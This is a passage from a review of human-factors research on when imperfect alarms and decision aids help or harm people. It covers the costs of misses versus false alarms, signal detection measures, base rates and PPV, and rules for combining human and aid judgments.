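Misses reduce this saving because the person has to go back to checking. False alarms make the person check a gauge that turns out to be normal, and they also slow responses to real failures.

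So far, this explains only why a poor aid helps less than a good one. People who check the gauge as often as they would without the aid should be no worse off for having it. An aid does harm only if people check more often or respond later than they would alone, or accept advice they would otherwise have recognised as wrong. All three happened in experiments at the University of Illinois, where Wickens and Dixon worked.

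An aid can also be hard to ignore. Wickens and Colcombe point out that an auditory alert can pull attention away from a visual task, even one with a higher priority. People may also not realise that they would do better without the aid. In the Illinois gauge and eye-tracking experiments, each participant worked in only one condition, so participants could not compare their own performance with and without the aid.

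### Two aids that were right equally often

The gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues offers the most detailed evidence. It had four groups of eight students: a baseline group, a group with a perfect aid, and two groups whose aids had a reliability of 0.60, one prone to misses and the other to false alarms. A failure occurred on half of the 80 trials.

The gauge was deliberately hard to read. A bar showed thousands and a needle showed hundreds, and participants had to work out whether the total lay within a safe range, such as 5,500 ± 800, that changed on every trial. The joystick task was in the upper part of the screen, about 12 degrees of visual angle from the gauge. Participants were told to give both tasks equal priority and could earn a bonus for good performance.

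They also knew whether their aid was perfect and, if not, which kind of error it made, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether their own response was right. People with the false-alarm-prone aid could ignore the gauge until a voice announced a failure, because silence was always correct. Those with the miss-prone aid could respond to every alarm at once, because its alarms were always true, and otherwise watch the gauge as an unaided person would. Anyone who used the aids this way should have performed at least as well as the baseline group.

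The groups' average results were as follows:

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Miss-prone aid | False-alarm-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' d′ in detecting failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.61 | 2.04 |
| Response time to failures that the aid announced | 0.91 s (same trials, no alarm) | 0.41 s | 0.37 s | 1.69 s |
| Tracking error before any failure or alarm | 98 or 131 | 131 or 98 | 182 | 243 |

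Dixon and colleagues report a tracking error of 131 with the perfect aid and 98 without an aid. These figures are probably the wrong way round, because a lower error is better and the text describes the perfect aid as an improvement that came close to significance. Either way, both groups with imperfect aids tracked less accurately than both other groups. The two imperfect-aid groups did not differ significantly from each other.

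Participants in the false-alarm-prone group agreed with 35% of the aid's false alarms, or about 11 of the 32. An unaided person with a d′ of 3.03 and no bias would wrongly report a failure on only about two of 32 such trials. So the aid seems to have caused roughly nine extra errors per participant, even though the gauge showed the correct answer. The group also took nearly twice as long to respond to true alarms as people without an aid took to notice the same failures.

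The miss-prone group caught 95% of the failures that their aid missed. Most of their errors were reports of failures that had not happened. They made these on 18% of the trials when the aid was correctly silent, compared with 7% for the perfect-aid group. Expecting the aid to miss failures may have made the miss-prone group too ready to see them. They responded very quickly when the alarm did sound.

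### Why false alarms affected the silent periods

The tracking result for the false-alarm-prone group does not fit the simplest version of the attention account. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking only from the start of each trial until a failure or false alarm began. The group had no reason to look at the gauge during this time, because their aid never missed a failure. Yet their tracking error was about twice that of the baseline group. Interruptions from alarms cannot have directly caused this, since no alarm had yet sounded in that trial.

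Dixon and colleagues suggest three possible causes. One is the number of alarms. The false-alarm-prone aid gave an alarm on 72 of the 80 trials, compared with 40 for the perfect aid and eight for the miss-prone aid. Given when they measured tracking, the number of alarms would explain the result only if the disruption carried over from one trial to the next.

Another possible explanation is that people notice false alarms more than misses, so false alarms damage general trust in the aid more. This is plausible in many settings but less convincing here, because the miss-prone group caught nearly all of their aid's misses themselves and the coloured flash would have revealed the rest.

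Participants may also have looked at the gauge early to prepare for an alarm. Dixon and colleagues doubt this because the group responded slowly. But looking early would have been reasonable, since an alarm came on nine trials out of ten, was a poor indicator of a failure, and required mental arithmetic with a new safe range to check. Participants could still have responded slowly if they then checked the gauge again. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it did not record where participants were looking.

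Other researchers have found a similar asymmetry. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) reports that people's response to alarms depended on the PPV and was largely unaffected by the NPV, while their trust in silence depended on both. False alarms therefore made people more cautious even when the aid was silent.

The evidence is mixed. *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, a chapter from the US Army Research Laboratory, contrasts the gauge experiment with the drone flight that Dixon and Wickens published in 2006, where false alarms and misses seemed to have fairly separate effects. It suggests that differences in people's ability to switch attention could explain the conflict. Dixon and colleagues see less of a conflict. They argue that false alarms in the drone flight also tended to affect behaviour when the aid was silent,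 but that the measures of concurrent performance were too insensitive to establish this.

### What a reliability of 0.60 leaves out

The two imperfect aids in the gauge experiment had the same reliability but gave participants very different information. A hypothetical aid with equal numbers of misses and false alarms would have differed from both. The table compares all three over 80 trials, half of which had a failure.

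| | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 40 | 8 | 24 |
| Misses | 0 | 32 | 16 |
| False alarms | 32 | 0 | 16 |
| Correct rejections | 8 | 40 | 24 |
| Reliability | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| PPV | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| NPV | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| d′ of the aid | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.51 |

For the balanced aid, the hit rate is 0.60 and the false-alarm rate is 0.40, so d′ = 0.253 − (−0.253) = 0.51. The false-alarm-prone aid has a hit rate of 1, which the half-error correction changes to 39.5/40, or 0.9875. Its false-alarm rate is 32/40, or 0.80, so d′ = 2.24 − 0.84 = 1.40. The miss-prone aid has the miss and false-alarm rates swapped, so its d′ is the same.

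By this measure, the one-sided aids were much better detectors than the balanced aid, although all three were right equally often, because a one-sided aid was completely trustworthy on a few trials. The false-alarm-prone aid was silent on eight trials, and on those there was certainly no failure. On the other 72 trials, its alarm raised the probability of a failure only from 50% to 56%. The balanced aid never provided certainty, but its alarms raised the probability of a failure from 50% to 60%, and its silences lowered it to 40%.

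The d′ of 1.40 is only approximate because it depends on the half-error correction. With ten times as many trials and the same error proportions, the correction would have less effect and d′ would be 2.18. The hit rate and false-alarm rate describe a one-sided aid more reliably than d′ does.

Dixon and colleagues did not test a balanced aid with a reliability of 0.60, so an experimenter also cannot assume that one would do the same harm as the aids in the gauge experiment. It would give 40 alarms instead of 72 or 8, and participants could not fully trust either its alarms or its silence.

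### Where drone pilots looked

Recording eye movements makes the attention account easier to test, and Wickens and colleagues did so in their drone experiment. Busy pilots in that experiment detected far fewer failures with an imperfect alert than without one. The false-alarm-prone alert gave three false alarms and missed one of the ten failures, and the miss-prone alert missed three and gave one false alarm.

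During quieter periods, the pilots had to search an image of the ground for small, camouflaged targets while keeping the drone on course. Wickens and colleagues measured how much time the pilots spent looking at the image and at the gauges. They also measured how long the pilots took to look at the gauges when a failure or alert came during a busy period.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
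|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Time spent looking at the ground image | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Camouflaged targets found | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges, high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |

Pilots with the miss-prone alert looked at the gauges significantly more than pilots with no alert. The attention account explains harm by this kind of over-checking. Pilots with the miss-prone alert also found fewer camouflaged targets, although group differences on this task were only marginal (p = 0.10). Despite the extra checking, they still missed failures when they became busy.

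Pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert looked at the gauges about as much as unaided pilots did, even though the alert announced nine of the ten failures. When an alert sounded during a busy period, they took 16 seconds to look, compared with 4.5 seconds for pilots with a perfect alert. Their responses were about 18 seconds slower. The later first look accounts for most of that delay, and Wickens and colleagues attribute the remaining seven seconds or so to pilots then checking whether the alert was true.

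In the gauge experiment, people with a false-alarm-prone aid lost accuracy mainly by believing false alarms. The drone pilots instead failed to act on true ones. Someone who obeyed every alert would have detected nine of the session's ten failures, but these pilots detected only 42% in busy periods. Time pressure may explain the difference. A failure lasted 30 seconds, so a pilot who stayed with the target and then double-checked the gauges could easily run out of time.

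These eye movements should be interpreted with some caution. Their link to the drop in detection is indirect, because the time spent looking at each part of the display comes from quiet periods and the drop came in busy ones. The percentages for the whole display also add up to more than 100 in every group. The unaided pilots' 19-second delay is hard to reconcile with their average response time of 11.5 seconds, since they could not respond to a failure before looking at the gauges. Comparing the aided groups with each other is more useful than comparing them with the baseline.

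In the 2006 drone flight by Dixon and Wickens, the gauges had green and red zones, so checking them took almost no thought. In Rein and colleagues' re-analysis, average performance was still worse than the baseline at both 0.64 and 0.80 reliability. An imperfect aid can therefore do harm even when the gauges are easy to check.

### When the same errors do less damage

In another drone experiment from the Illinois laboratory, however, an aid with a reliability as low as 0.6 improved performance. Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, gave participants an aid for finding military targets, a very difficult task, rather than for watching gauges. The aid may have helped because a hard search demands so much attention that even poor advice about where the targets are saves some of it.

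The type of error still mattered. Wickens, Dixon and Johnson also varied which task participants were to prioritize, and found that directing attention to a false-alarm-prone aid worsened overall performance. According to Dixon and colleagues, false alarms in this experiment disrupted the concurrent task at least as much as misses did.

However, false alarms do not always harm the concurrent task. In Wickens and Colcombe's traffic-display experiments, pilots complied less with the false-alarm-prone alert than with the balanced one, but they did better at the joystick task and detected conflicts more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe describe two opposing effects. Fewer misses let people ignore the traffic display while the alert is silent, but more alarms interrupt them more often.

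In their experiments, the benefit of fewer misses was apparently larger than the harm of more alarms. Alarms rose only from 46 to 58 over 80 occasions, while misses fell by more than half. The false-alarm-prone aid in the gauge experiment gave 32 more alarms than the perfect aid and had no fewer misses, so it had no such benefit. The traffic-display result is weaker evidence than it might seem, because different pilots used the two alerts in separate experiments and there was no baseline condition.

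### The Berlin experiment

The strongest evidence that a poor aid does not necessarily reduce performance comes from a Berlin experiment by Onnasch and colleagues. Sixty-five students, divided into five groups, performed three tasks of equal priority: keeping a cursor on target, pumping fuel between tanks to maintain the right levels, and watching four engine gauges for malfunctions. Each of three ten-minute blocks contained 16 malfunctions, which each disappeared after ten seconds if the student did not respond.

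One group had no alarm. For the others, a red light above the gauges signalled malfunctions with a hit rate of 68.75%, 75%, 87.5% or 93.75%, so it missed five, four, two or one in each block. There were no false alarms. Participants still had to find the affected gauge and press the right key.

An earlier account by Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, in *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, also gives the share of the alarm's misses that participants caught themselves. The main results from both accounts were these:

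| Malfunctions announced | Detected by person and alarm together | Alarm's misses caught by the person | Tracking error, first block | Tracking error, third block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 73.2% | – | 131.8 | 124.6 |
| 68.75% | 90.7% | 74.9% | 117.6 | 126.9 |
| 75% | 92.5% | 70.5% | 136.1 | 126.8 |
| 87.5% | 93.3% | 57.7% | 144.6 | 127.6 |
| 93.75% | 95.8% | 51.3% | 137.8 | 129.6 |

Every group with an alarm detected significantly more malfunctions than the group without one. The differences between the four alarm groups were not significant.

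The third column helps explain why even the worst alarm was useful. Participants who had it caught 75% of the malfunctions it missed, which is almost exactly the share of all malfunctions that unaided participants caught. They were still monitoring about as well as people without an alarm, and the alarm helped them with the 69% of malfunctions it detected. People with better alarms tended to catch a smaller share of the misses, though this trend was not significant. They still detected at least as many malfunctions overall because their alarms missed so few.

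Eye movements showed that the group with the worst alarm spent a growing share of its time looking at the engine gauges over the three blocks, much like the group without an alarm. In the two groups with the best alarms, this share stayed low. The increase in the worst-alarm group came almost entirely while the alarm was silent, as expected for an aid whose only errors are misses. Onnasch and colleagues conclude that the worst alarm gave people no relief from monitoring, even though it helped them detect more malfunctions.

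The extra attention came mainly from the joystick task. The group with the worst alarm was the only one whose tracking got worse, with its error rising from 117.6 in the first block to 126.9 in the third. But it started with the best tracking and ended level with the others. Onnasch and colleagues had predicted that this group would do worse on the concurrent tasks than the unaided group, but it did not. Performance on the fuel task did not differ between the groups either.

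The group may have trusted the alarm too much at first and then learned to check for misses. With only 13 people in each group, this one could also have started with better trackers by chance and later lost that advantage. The shift in where people looked supports the first explanation. After the second block, the group's average estimate of the alarm's reliability was 67%, which was accurate.

The tracking task may not have been sensitive enough to show any harm. Even with the best alarms, which clearly reduced the time spent on the gauges, participants tracked no better than the unaided group. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that participants were already tracking as well as they could, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this from their data. They also warn that people might not be able to keep up such demanding monitoring for much longer than the experiment's 30 minutes.

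### Which task suffers

A poor aid can harm performance on the aided task, the concurrent task or both, depending on the kind of error and on which task people try to protect. False alarms have the clearest effect on the aided task. In the gauge experiment they made people slower and less accurate than the baseline group, and in the eye-tracking experiment they led pilots to miss more than half of the failures in busy periods. Performance on the concurrent task also suffered in the gauge experiment, but tracking was better in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, so a poor aid does not always harm the concurrent task.

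When an aid misses events, it mainly draws attention away from other tasks, because people keep checking for events themselves. If they have time to check, as in the Berlin experiment, they may detect more events than they would without the aid but do worse on their other tasks. If they are too busy to check, they can do worse on the aided task too. The miss-prone alert in the eye-tracking experiment signaled 70% of the failures, nearly the same share as the worst alarm in the Berlin experiment, but in busy periods pilots with it did much worse than unaided pilots.

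The instructions may explain part of this contrast. The drone pilots protected their main job of inspecting targets at the expense of the gauges, whereas the Berlin students had to treat all three tasks as equally important and so had more reason to keep monitoring. The students also needed more help, since without an aid they missed about a quarter of the malfunctions, while the pilots detected nearly all the failures.

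In the gauge experiment, the group with the miss-prone aid was not significantly worse than the baseline at detection, the aided task, but its average tracking error was considerably higher. An experimenter who measured only detection would have missed this possible harm. The evidence on tracking is incomplete, though, because Dixon and colleagues compared the baseline with the two imperfect-aid groups together and did not report a separate test for the miss-prone group.

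## Why the lowest useful level depends on the user's own accuracy

A poor aid can do harm even when a person has no other task. Someone sorting images one at a time still has to decide what to do when the aid disagrees with them. Whether the aid helps depends on how its accuracy compares with theirs and on how they settle these disagreements.

### Rules for combining two judgments

Suppose a person who is right 80% of the time without help uses an aid that is right 60%, 70% or 90% of the time. If events and non-events are equally common and neither the person nor the aid is biased towards alarms, accuracy can be converted directly into sensitivity with the formula d′ = 2 × z(accuracy). The person has a d′ of 1.68, and the three aids have a d′ of 0.51, 1.05 and 2.56.

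The best possible rule weights each source of evidence by its sensitivity. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the result:

team d′ = √(d′human² + d′aid²)

The aid's squared d′ is never negative, so the team cannot do worse than the person alone. With the 60% aid, the team's d′ is √(1.68² + 0.51²) = 1.76, or an accuracy of 81.0%. The crossover point under this rule is 50%, where the aid is guessing. The formula assumes that the aid reports how strong its evidence is and that its errors are unrelated to the person's.

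Most scripted aids give only an alarm or silence, which discards some of that information. Users of such an aid do best if they demand less evidence for a signal after an alarm and more after silence, by an amount that depends on the aid's PPV and NPV. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a 2025 experiment, gives the formulas. According to these formulas, the 60% aid raises the person's accuracy from 80% to 80.7%. The gain is tiny, but the crossover point is still 50%.

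Meyer and Kuchar also offer a shortcut for yes/no aids, which subtracts 0.3 × d′human × d′aid under the square root. It works well for most aids but not for very weak ones. If the aid's d′ is less than 0.3 times the person's, the shortcut gives a team d′ below the person's own, which cannot happen when someone uses an aid optimally. For a person who is right 80% of the time, the threshold is an aid reliability of almost exactly 60%.

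People may not know how much weight each source deserves. Bartlett and McCarley list several simpler rules from research on group decisions. One is to weight both sources equally, which gives

team d′ = (d′human + d′aid) / √2

When a person gives the aid's evidence the same weight as their own, the combined d′ exceeds the person's own d′ only if the aid's d′ is more than √2 − 1, or about 0.41, times the person's. For a person who is 80% accurate alone, the aid needs a d′ of at least 0.70, which corresponds to a reliability of 64%. A weaker aid lowers accuracy because its random errors get as much weight as the person's better evidence.

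Under the "best decides" rule, either the person or the aid makes every decision, depending on which is more accurate. The aid therefore makes a difference only if it is more accurate than the person, in which case it replaces them.

Another rule is to settle every disagreement by tossing a coin, which amounts to following the aid on a random half of trials:

team accuracy = ½ × human accuracy + ½ × aid accuracy

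The team's accuracy is the mean of the person's and the aid's, so the aid helps only if it is more accurate than the person. The same condition applies if the person follows the aid on any other fixed share of trials, chosen at random. A larger share increases the benefit of a good aid and the harm of a bad one, but it does not change how accurate the aid must be to help. In probability matching, for example, the share equals the aid's reliability.

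The table shows the accuracy that each rule gives a person who is right 80% of the time alone.

| Rule | 60% aid | 70% aid | 90% aid | Crossover point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting, aid reports strength of evidence | 81.0% | 83.9% | 93.7% | 50% |
| Optimal use of a yes/no aid | 80.7% | 82.7% | 91.8% | 50% |
| Equal weighting, aid reports strength of evidence | 78.1% | 83.3% | 93.3% | 64% |
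| Best decides | 80% | 80% | 90% | Helps above 80%, never harms |
| Follow the aid on a random half of trials | 70% | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Probability matching | 68% | 73% | 89% | 80% |

The crossover point is the same for everyone only under optimal use. Under equal weighting, it is 59% for someone who is right 70% of the time when working alone and 70% for someone who is right 90% of the time. Under random deferral, it equals the person's own accuracy. For the person who is right 90% of the time, a 70% aid therefore helps under optimal use, makes no difference under equal weighting and does harm under random deferral.

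The lowest useful level can also depend on the measure of performance. If the person reports an event whenever either they or the aid detects one, their accuracy is again the mean of their unaided accuracy and the aid's reliability, and the crossover point is 80%. Their d′, however, starts to exceed its unaided value at a reliability of about 69%. The rule makes the person much readier to report events, which lowers accuracy when half the trials contain no event but does not lower d′.

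### Knowing when the aid is wrong

Someone who follows an aid at random is as likely to accept bad advice as good advice. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013) gives an example in which considering the advice also takes time. The user is right 60% of the time alone, and the aid is right 70% of the time. The user accepts half of the advice. After rejecting the other half, they have less time to solve the problem themselves and are right only 40% of the time. Their overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.55, which is worse than either the user or the aid alone.

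With these figures, the aid must be right more than 80% of the time to improve on the user's unaided accuracy of 60%. The lost time puts the crossover point 20 percentage points above the user's own accuracy.

The result changes if the user can tell good advice from bad. If they accept 70% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice, their accuracy rises to 66%. In another example, the aid is right only 55% of the time, less often than the user. The user accepts 90% of its correct advice and 10% of its wrong advice, and reaches 68% accuracy, so even an aid that is less accurate than its user can be worth having.

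These probabilities are illustrations, and a user who is less accurate than the aid may have trouble spotting its errors. Lehner and colleagues argue that designers should not assume without good reason that users can spot them, though they suggest that users can learn to do so by learning how the aid works. When a script places errors at random, participants have no pattern to learn and can catch an error only by looking at the raw data. Such experiments may therefore overstate how reliable an aid with predictable weaknesses needs to be.

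### How people use a very good aid

Bartlett and McCarley tested which rule people follow by comparing participants' performance with the predictions of seven rules. In three experiments, just over 100 people sorted the blue and orange dot images with and without the 93% reliable aid. They knew the aid's reliability and learned after each image whether their answer was right.

The participants were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, but they would have done even better by copying the aid's answer every time. Across the three experiments, their aided d′ was 0.69 below the best possible result with a yes/no aid. It fell between the predictions of the coin toss and best-decides rules and was closest to the prediction of probability matching.

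In two of the experiments the aid also reported how strong its evidence was, which should have helped people decide when to overrule it, but they did no better than participants who saw only "orange" or "blue". Awarding points for correct answers made no clear difference either. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018) describes further experiments that presented the aid's confidence in other forms, including likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions, and people still used the aid inefficiently.

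Although probability matching roughly predicted how well people did, they were probably not using it. They went along with the aid's answers much less than that rule requires. Two other explanations fitted the data about equally well:

- People adjusted their criterion in the direction of the aid's answer, but only by about half the ideal amount.
- Each person settled disagreements at random, with some nearly always following the aid and others almost never doing so.

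Bartlett and McCarley prefer the first explanation, partly because people in many other detection tasks also adjust their criterion too little. The two explanations predict different crossover points. Someone who always makes half the ideal adjustment gets some benefit from any informative aid, whereas someone who defers at random loses accuracy whenever the aid is less accurate than they are. An experiment with an aid that is right 93% of the time cannot distinguish the two explanations well, because the aid helps under both.

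### Why people seem to use a poor aid better

A later experiment included an aid that was probably much less accurate than the participants. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, used the same task with aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The 85% and 96% aids helped people tell the two kinds of image apart, but the 60% aid did not. Yet people came closest to the best performance possible with their aid when it was 60% reliable, and fell further short as reliability rose.

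Someone who is right 84% of the time alone would gain only about half a percentage point by using the 60% aid perfectly. Following it on a random half of trials would reduce their accuracy to 72%. Since participants with this aid performed close to the ideal, they cannot on average have followed it that often. The result fits people giving the aid too little weight better than it fits people choosing at random between the aid and their own judgment.

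Bartlett and McCarley call the pattern ironic because people made the least efficient use of the aids that could have helped them most. People tended to give every aid too little weight. This did less harm when the aid was poor, because a poor aid should get little weight anyway, so their more efficient use of poor aids did not reflect greater skill.

The same calculation for the person who is 80% accurate shows how the accuracy lost through a mistake depends on the aid's reliability. The table gives this loss in percentage points, compared with the best possible use of a yes/no aid.

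| Mistake | 60% aid | 70% aid | 90% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the aid completely | 0.7 | 2.7 | 11.8 |
| Treating every aid as if it were right 90% of the time | 8.8 | 4.2 | 0 |

In a session of 80 occasions, a person who ignores a 60% aid loses about half a correct answer, which no experiment could detect in one participant. The same person loses more than nine by ignoring a 90% aid. Ignoring the aid is the most common form of poor use, and it is therefore easier to detect when the aid is more reliable. An experimenter who tested only a 60% aid might conclude that people use aids well, when the participants had ignored an aid that was hardly worth using.

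Trusting a weak aid too much, by contrast, can make users less accurate than they would be alone. Someone who is 80% accurate unaided drops to 72% if they treat a 60% aid as if it were right 90% of the time. Treating it as a 70% aid is enough to cancel the benefit. Meyer and Kuchar also conclude that trusting a weak aid too little does no harm compared with working alone, but trusting it too much can. In the experiments they review, people generally gave good aids too little weight and useless ones too much.

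An experiment on why people neglect good advice therefore needs an aid that is clearly more accurate than its participants, while one on why people accept bad advice needs an aid that is less accurate than they are. In both cases the experimenter has to know how accurate participants are without the aid, so the baseline condition helps the experimenter choose the aid's reliability as well as judge the result.

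### Harder tasks

Making the task harder lowers people's unaided accuracy, so a given aid can help them more. The experiment in *Leaving money on the table* (2025) varied task difficulty and aid reliability between groups. Its 127 participants did a detection task with and without an aid. Performance with the aid was always below the best possible level, and it fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

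The ironic pattern seen with the aid's accuracy also appears with the person's own accuracy. Someone who is right 80% of the time loses 11.8 percentage points by ignoring a 90% accurate aid, but would lose 25 points if a harder task reduced their unaided accuracy to 65%. People should depend on the aid more as the task gets harder, but *Leaving money on the table* concludes that they do not increase their dependence enough.

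People can benefit more from an aid on a hard task, even if they use less of its potential. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes two experiments in which students classified shapes as circles or ellipses, with aids that were right 82% or 50% of the time. In the second experiment, the 82% aid raised accuracy on the difficult shapes but not on the easy ones. The 50% aid, which was no better than guessing, did not significantly change accuracy, but students responded more slowly with it than without an aid.

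A person who followed a 50% aid on half of the trials would lose much accuracy, so these students evidently did not follow it that often. The first experiment is less informative about this because the analysis excluded four of its 36 students, probably the ones who depended on the aid most. They were excluded for being right less than half the time when the 82% aid gave wrong advice on difficult shapes.

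### Counting the same evidence twice

The calculations so far assume that the person and the aid make unrelated errors. This is often unrealistic outside the laboratory. If a doctor and a computer program examine the same X-ray, a misleading shadow can cause both to make the same error. Their agreement is then weaker evidence than agreement between independent judgments, and a doctor who treats the program's result as independent gives it too much weight.

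*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses this mistake mathematically. In its model, the person and the AI system each see some of the clues to an unknown quantity, and the person estimates that quantity from both sources. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI system's clues that the person already has. The person knows how accurate each source is but wrongly treats the two as independent.

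If the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI system improves the estimate. Above one half, the AI system helps only if

τ_AI > (τ₀ + τ_human) × (2λ − 1)

Here τ is precision, or 1 divided by the variance of a source's errors, and τ₀ is the precision of what anyone would know before seeing the clues. The threshold arises because counting the shared clues twice adds error, while the new clues reduce it. When most of the clues are shared, a weak AI system adds too few new ones to make up for the double counting.

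The threshold rises with the person's own precision. Suppose that two thirds of the AI system's clues are shared and that τ₀ is 1. A novice with a precision of 1 needs an AI system with a precision above 0.67, while an expert with a precision of 3 needs one above 1.33. The same AI system could therefore help the novice and harm the expert, even though both know exactly how accurate it is.

These are theoretical results about estimating a quantity, so the thresholds do not translate directly into reliability figures for an aid that gives alarms. Amin and colleagues also assume that double counting is the person's only mistake. Giving the aid too little weight, as Bartlett and McCarley's participants did, would partly offset the double counting.

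Scripted aids may also be a poor guide to real ones because their errors overlap less with the user's. The aid in the dot task did not analyse the images, so it was no more likely to be wrong on a confusing image than on a clear one. A real aid that analysed the dots would tend to fail on images that people also found difficult. At the same reliability, it would provide less new information, and people who took its agreement as independent confirmation could need a more reliable aid than the experiments suggest.

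### The skill of the participants in pooled estimates

This implies that a pooled crossover point, such as 0.70 or 0.65, partly reflects how skilled the sampled participants were. Neither regression accounted for participants' unaided accuracy, so this is an inference. Under equal weighting, random deferral or double counting of shared evidence, more accurate people need a better aid, so a more skilled sample would give a higher crossover point. If people used aids optimally, their skill would affect only the size of the benefit.

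Some of the results above fit this idea. Unaided people in the gauge experiment were as sensitive as an unbiased observer who is right about 94% of the time, and the imperfect aids made their performance worse. The Berlin students missed about a quarter of the malfunctions when working without an alarm, and even the worst alarm helped them. This comparison does not isolate the effect of skill, because the Berlin alarm gave no false alarms and the tasks differed in many other ways.

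Most participants in the pooled experiments were not experts at their task, so the estimates may be too low for experts. However, experts may also be better at recognising when an aid is wrong, which would lower the reliability they need, so the estimates could instead be too high.

Differences in skill can also hide harm within a single experiment. Suppose half the participants are right 60% of the time alone and half 90%, and all of them follow a 75%-accurate aid on a random half of trials. The weaker group improves to 67.5% and the stronger group falls to 82.5%. The average stays at 75%, so the crossover point would appear to be 75%, even though the aid made half the participants less accurate.

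## How rare events change what a reliability figure means

A crossover point depends on the base rate as well as on the participants' skill. Experimenters usually make events far more common than they are in real work. When the base rate changes, an aid's reliability changes, even if its hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. Its PPV, the share of its alarms that are true, can change much more.

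### Reliability as a weighted average

If b is the base rate, then

reliability = b × hit rate + (1 − b) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

An aid's reliability is the average of its success rates on events and non-events, weighted by how often each occurs. When events occur on 1% of occasions, non-events have 99% of the weight.

An aid that never gives an alarm has a hit rate of 0 and a false-alarm rate of 0. At a base rate of 1%, its reliability is 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, although it is useless. At a base rate of 50%, its reliability is only 0.50. If events occur on fewer than 30% of occasions, such an aid is more than 70% reliable.

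Rare events also affect the reliability figures of working aids. The table compares two aids that are equally sensitive (d′ of about 1.1) and equally reliable when half of all occasions contain an event.

| | Reliability at a base rate of 50% | Reliability at 10% | PPV at 50% | PPV at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate 0.8, false-alarm rate 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Hit rate 0.6, false-alarm rate 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

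When events become rarer, the first aid's reliability drops below the 0.70 threshold and the second's rises above it. The first aid makes more of its errors on non-events, which now carry most of the weight in the average.

The same would happen to the two cockpit alerts that Wickens and Colcombe tested. Both were 75% reliable with conflicts on 57.5% of occasions. If conflicts had occurred on only 10% of occasions, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, the balanced alert would have been 71% reliable and the false-alarm-prone alert 57%.

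### Why most alarms can be false

Bayes' rule gives the PPV:

PPV = (b × hit rate) / (b × hit rate + (1 − b) × false-alarm rate)

The numerator is the share of occasions with a true alarm, and the denominator is the share with any alarm. Consider an aid that is right on 90% of events and 90% of non-events. Its reliability is 0.90 at every base rate, but its PPV is not constant. Over 1,000 occasions it would produce these results:

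| Base rate | Events | Hits | False alarms | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 450 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 10 | 9 | 99 | 0.08 | 0.999 |

In the last row, the aid still catches nine events out of ten, but it has far more opportunities for false alarms than for hits because there are 990 non-events. An alarm is still informative, since it raises the probability of an event from 1% to 8%. The aid is almost always correct when it is silent, but a person without the aid who always assumed that nothing was wrong would be right 99% of the time.

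Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, explains how the people who build a detector and those who use it can judge it differently when threats are rare. In her example, an imaginary scanner checks 10,100 pieces of air cargo, 100 of which contain explosives. It flags 90 of the 100 dangerous items and 500 of the 10,000 harmless ones. The developers see a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, which look good. The operators have to open 590 items and find explosives in only 90 of them, so the PPV is 0.15.

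The scanner's reliability is 0.95. A scanner that passed every item would score 0.99 and let 100 bombs onto aircraft.

### Setting an alarm threshold for rare events

A designer can choose how much evidence a detector needs before it gives an alarm, but cannot make dangerous events more common. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) argue in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even a very sensitive detector with a very strict threshold often has a low PPV, because the dangerous condition is usually so rare.

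The next table shows the problem for a detector with a d′ of 3. This detector would be right 93% of the time if events and non-events were equally common and its threshold were neutral. Each row shows the same detector with a different threshold, from lenient to strict.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | PPV at a base rate of 10% | PPV at 1% | PPV at 0.1% | Reliability at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
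| 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.043 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.99 |

If one occasion in a thousand contains an event, even the strictest of these settings produces nearly three false alarms for each true alarm and misses half the events. The last column shows that, at a base rate of 1%, reliability is highest for the setting that misses the most events, so it is a poor guide to choosing a setting.

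Designers usually prefer a lenient threshold because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm. Wickens and Colcombe point out that when the base rate is low, keeping misses rare requires accepting many more false alarms. They attribute the point to Getty and colleagues and to a 1997 article by Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, among others. A designer should therefore work out how often the event will occur in use and what share of alarms will be true, instead of choosing a threshold from the hit rate alone.

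Signal detection theory has a standard rule for weighing rarity against cost. The detector should give an alarm when the evidence is more probable under an event than under a non-event by a factor of at least

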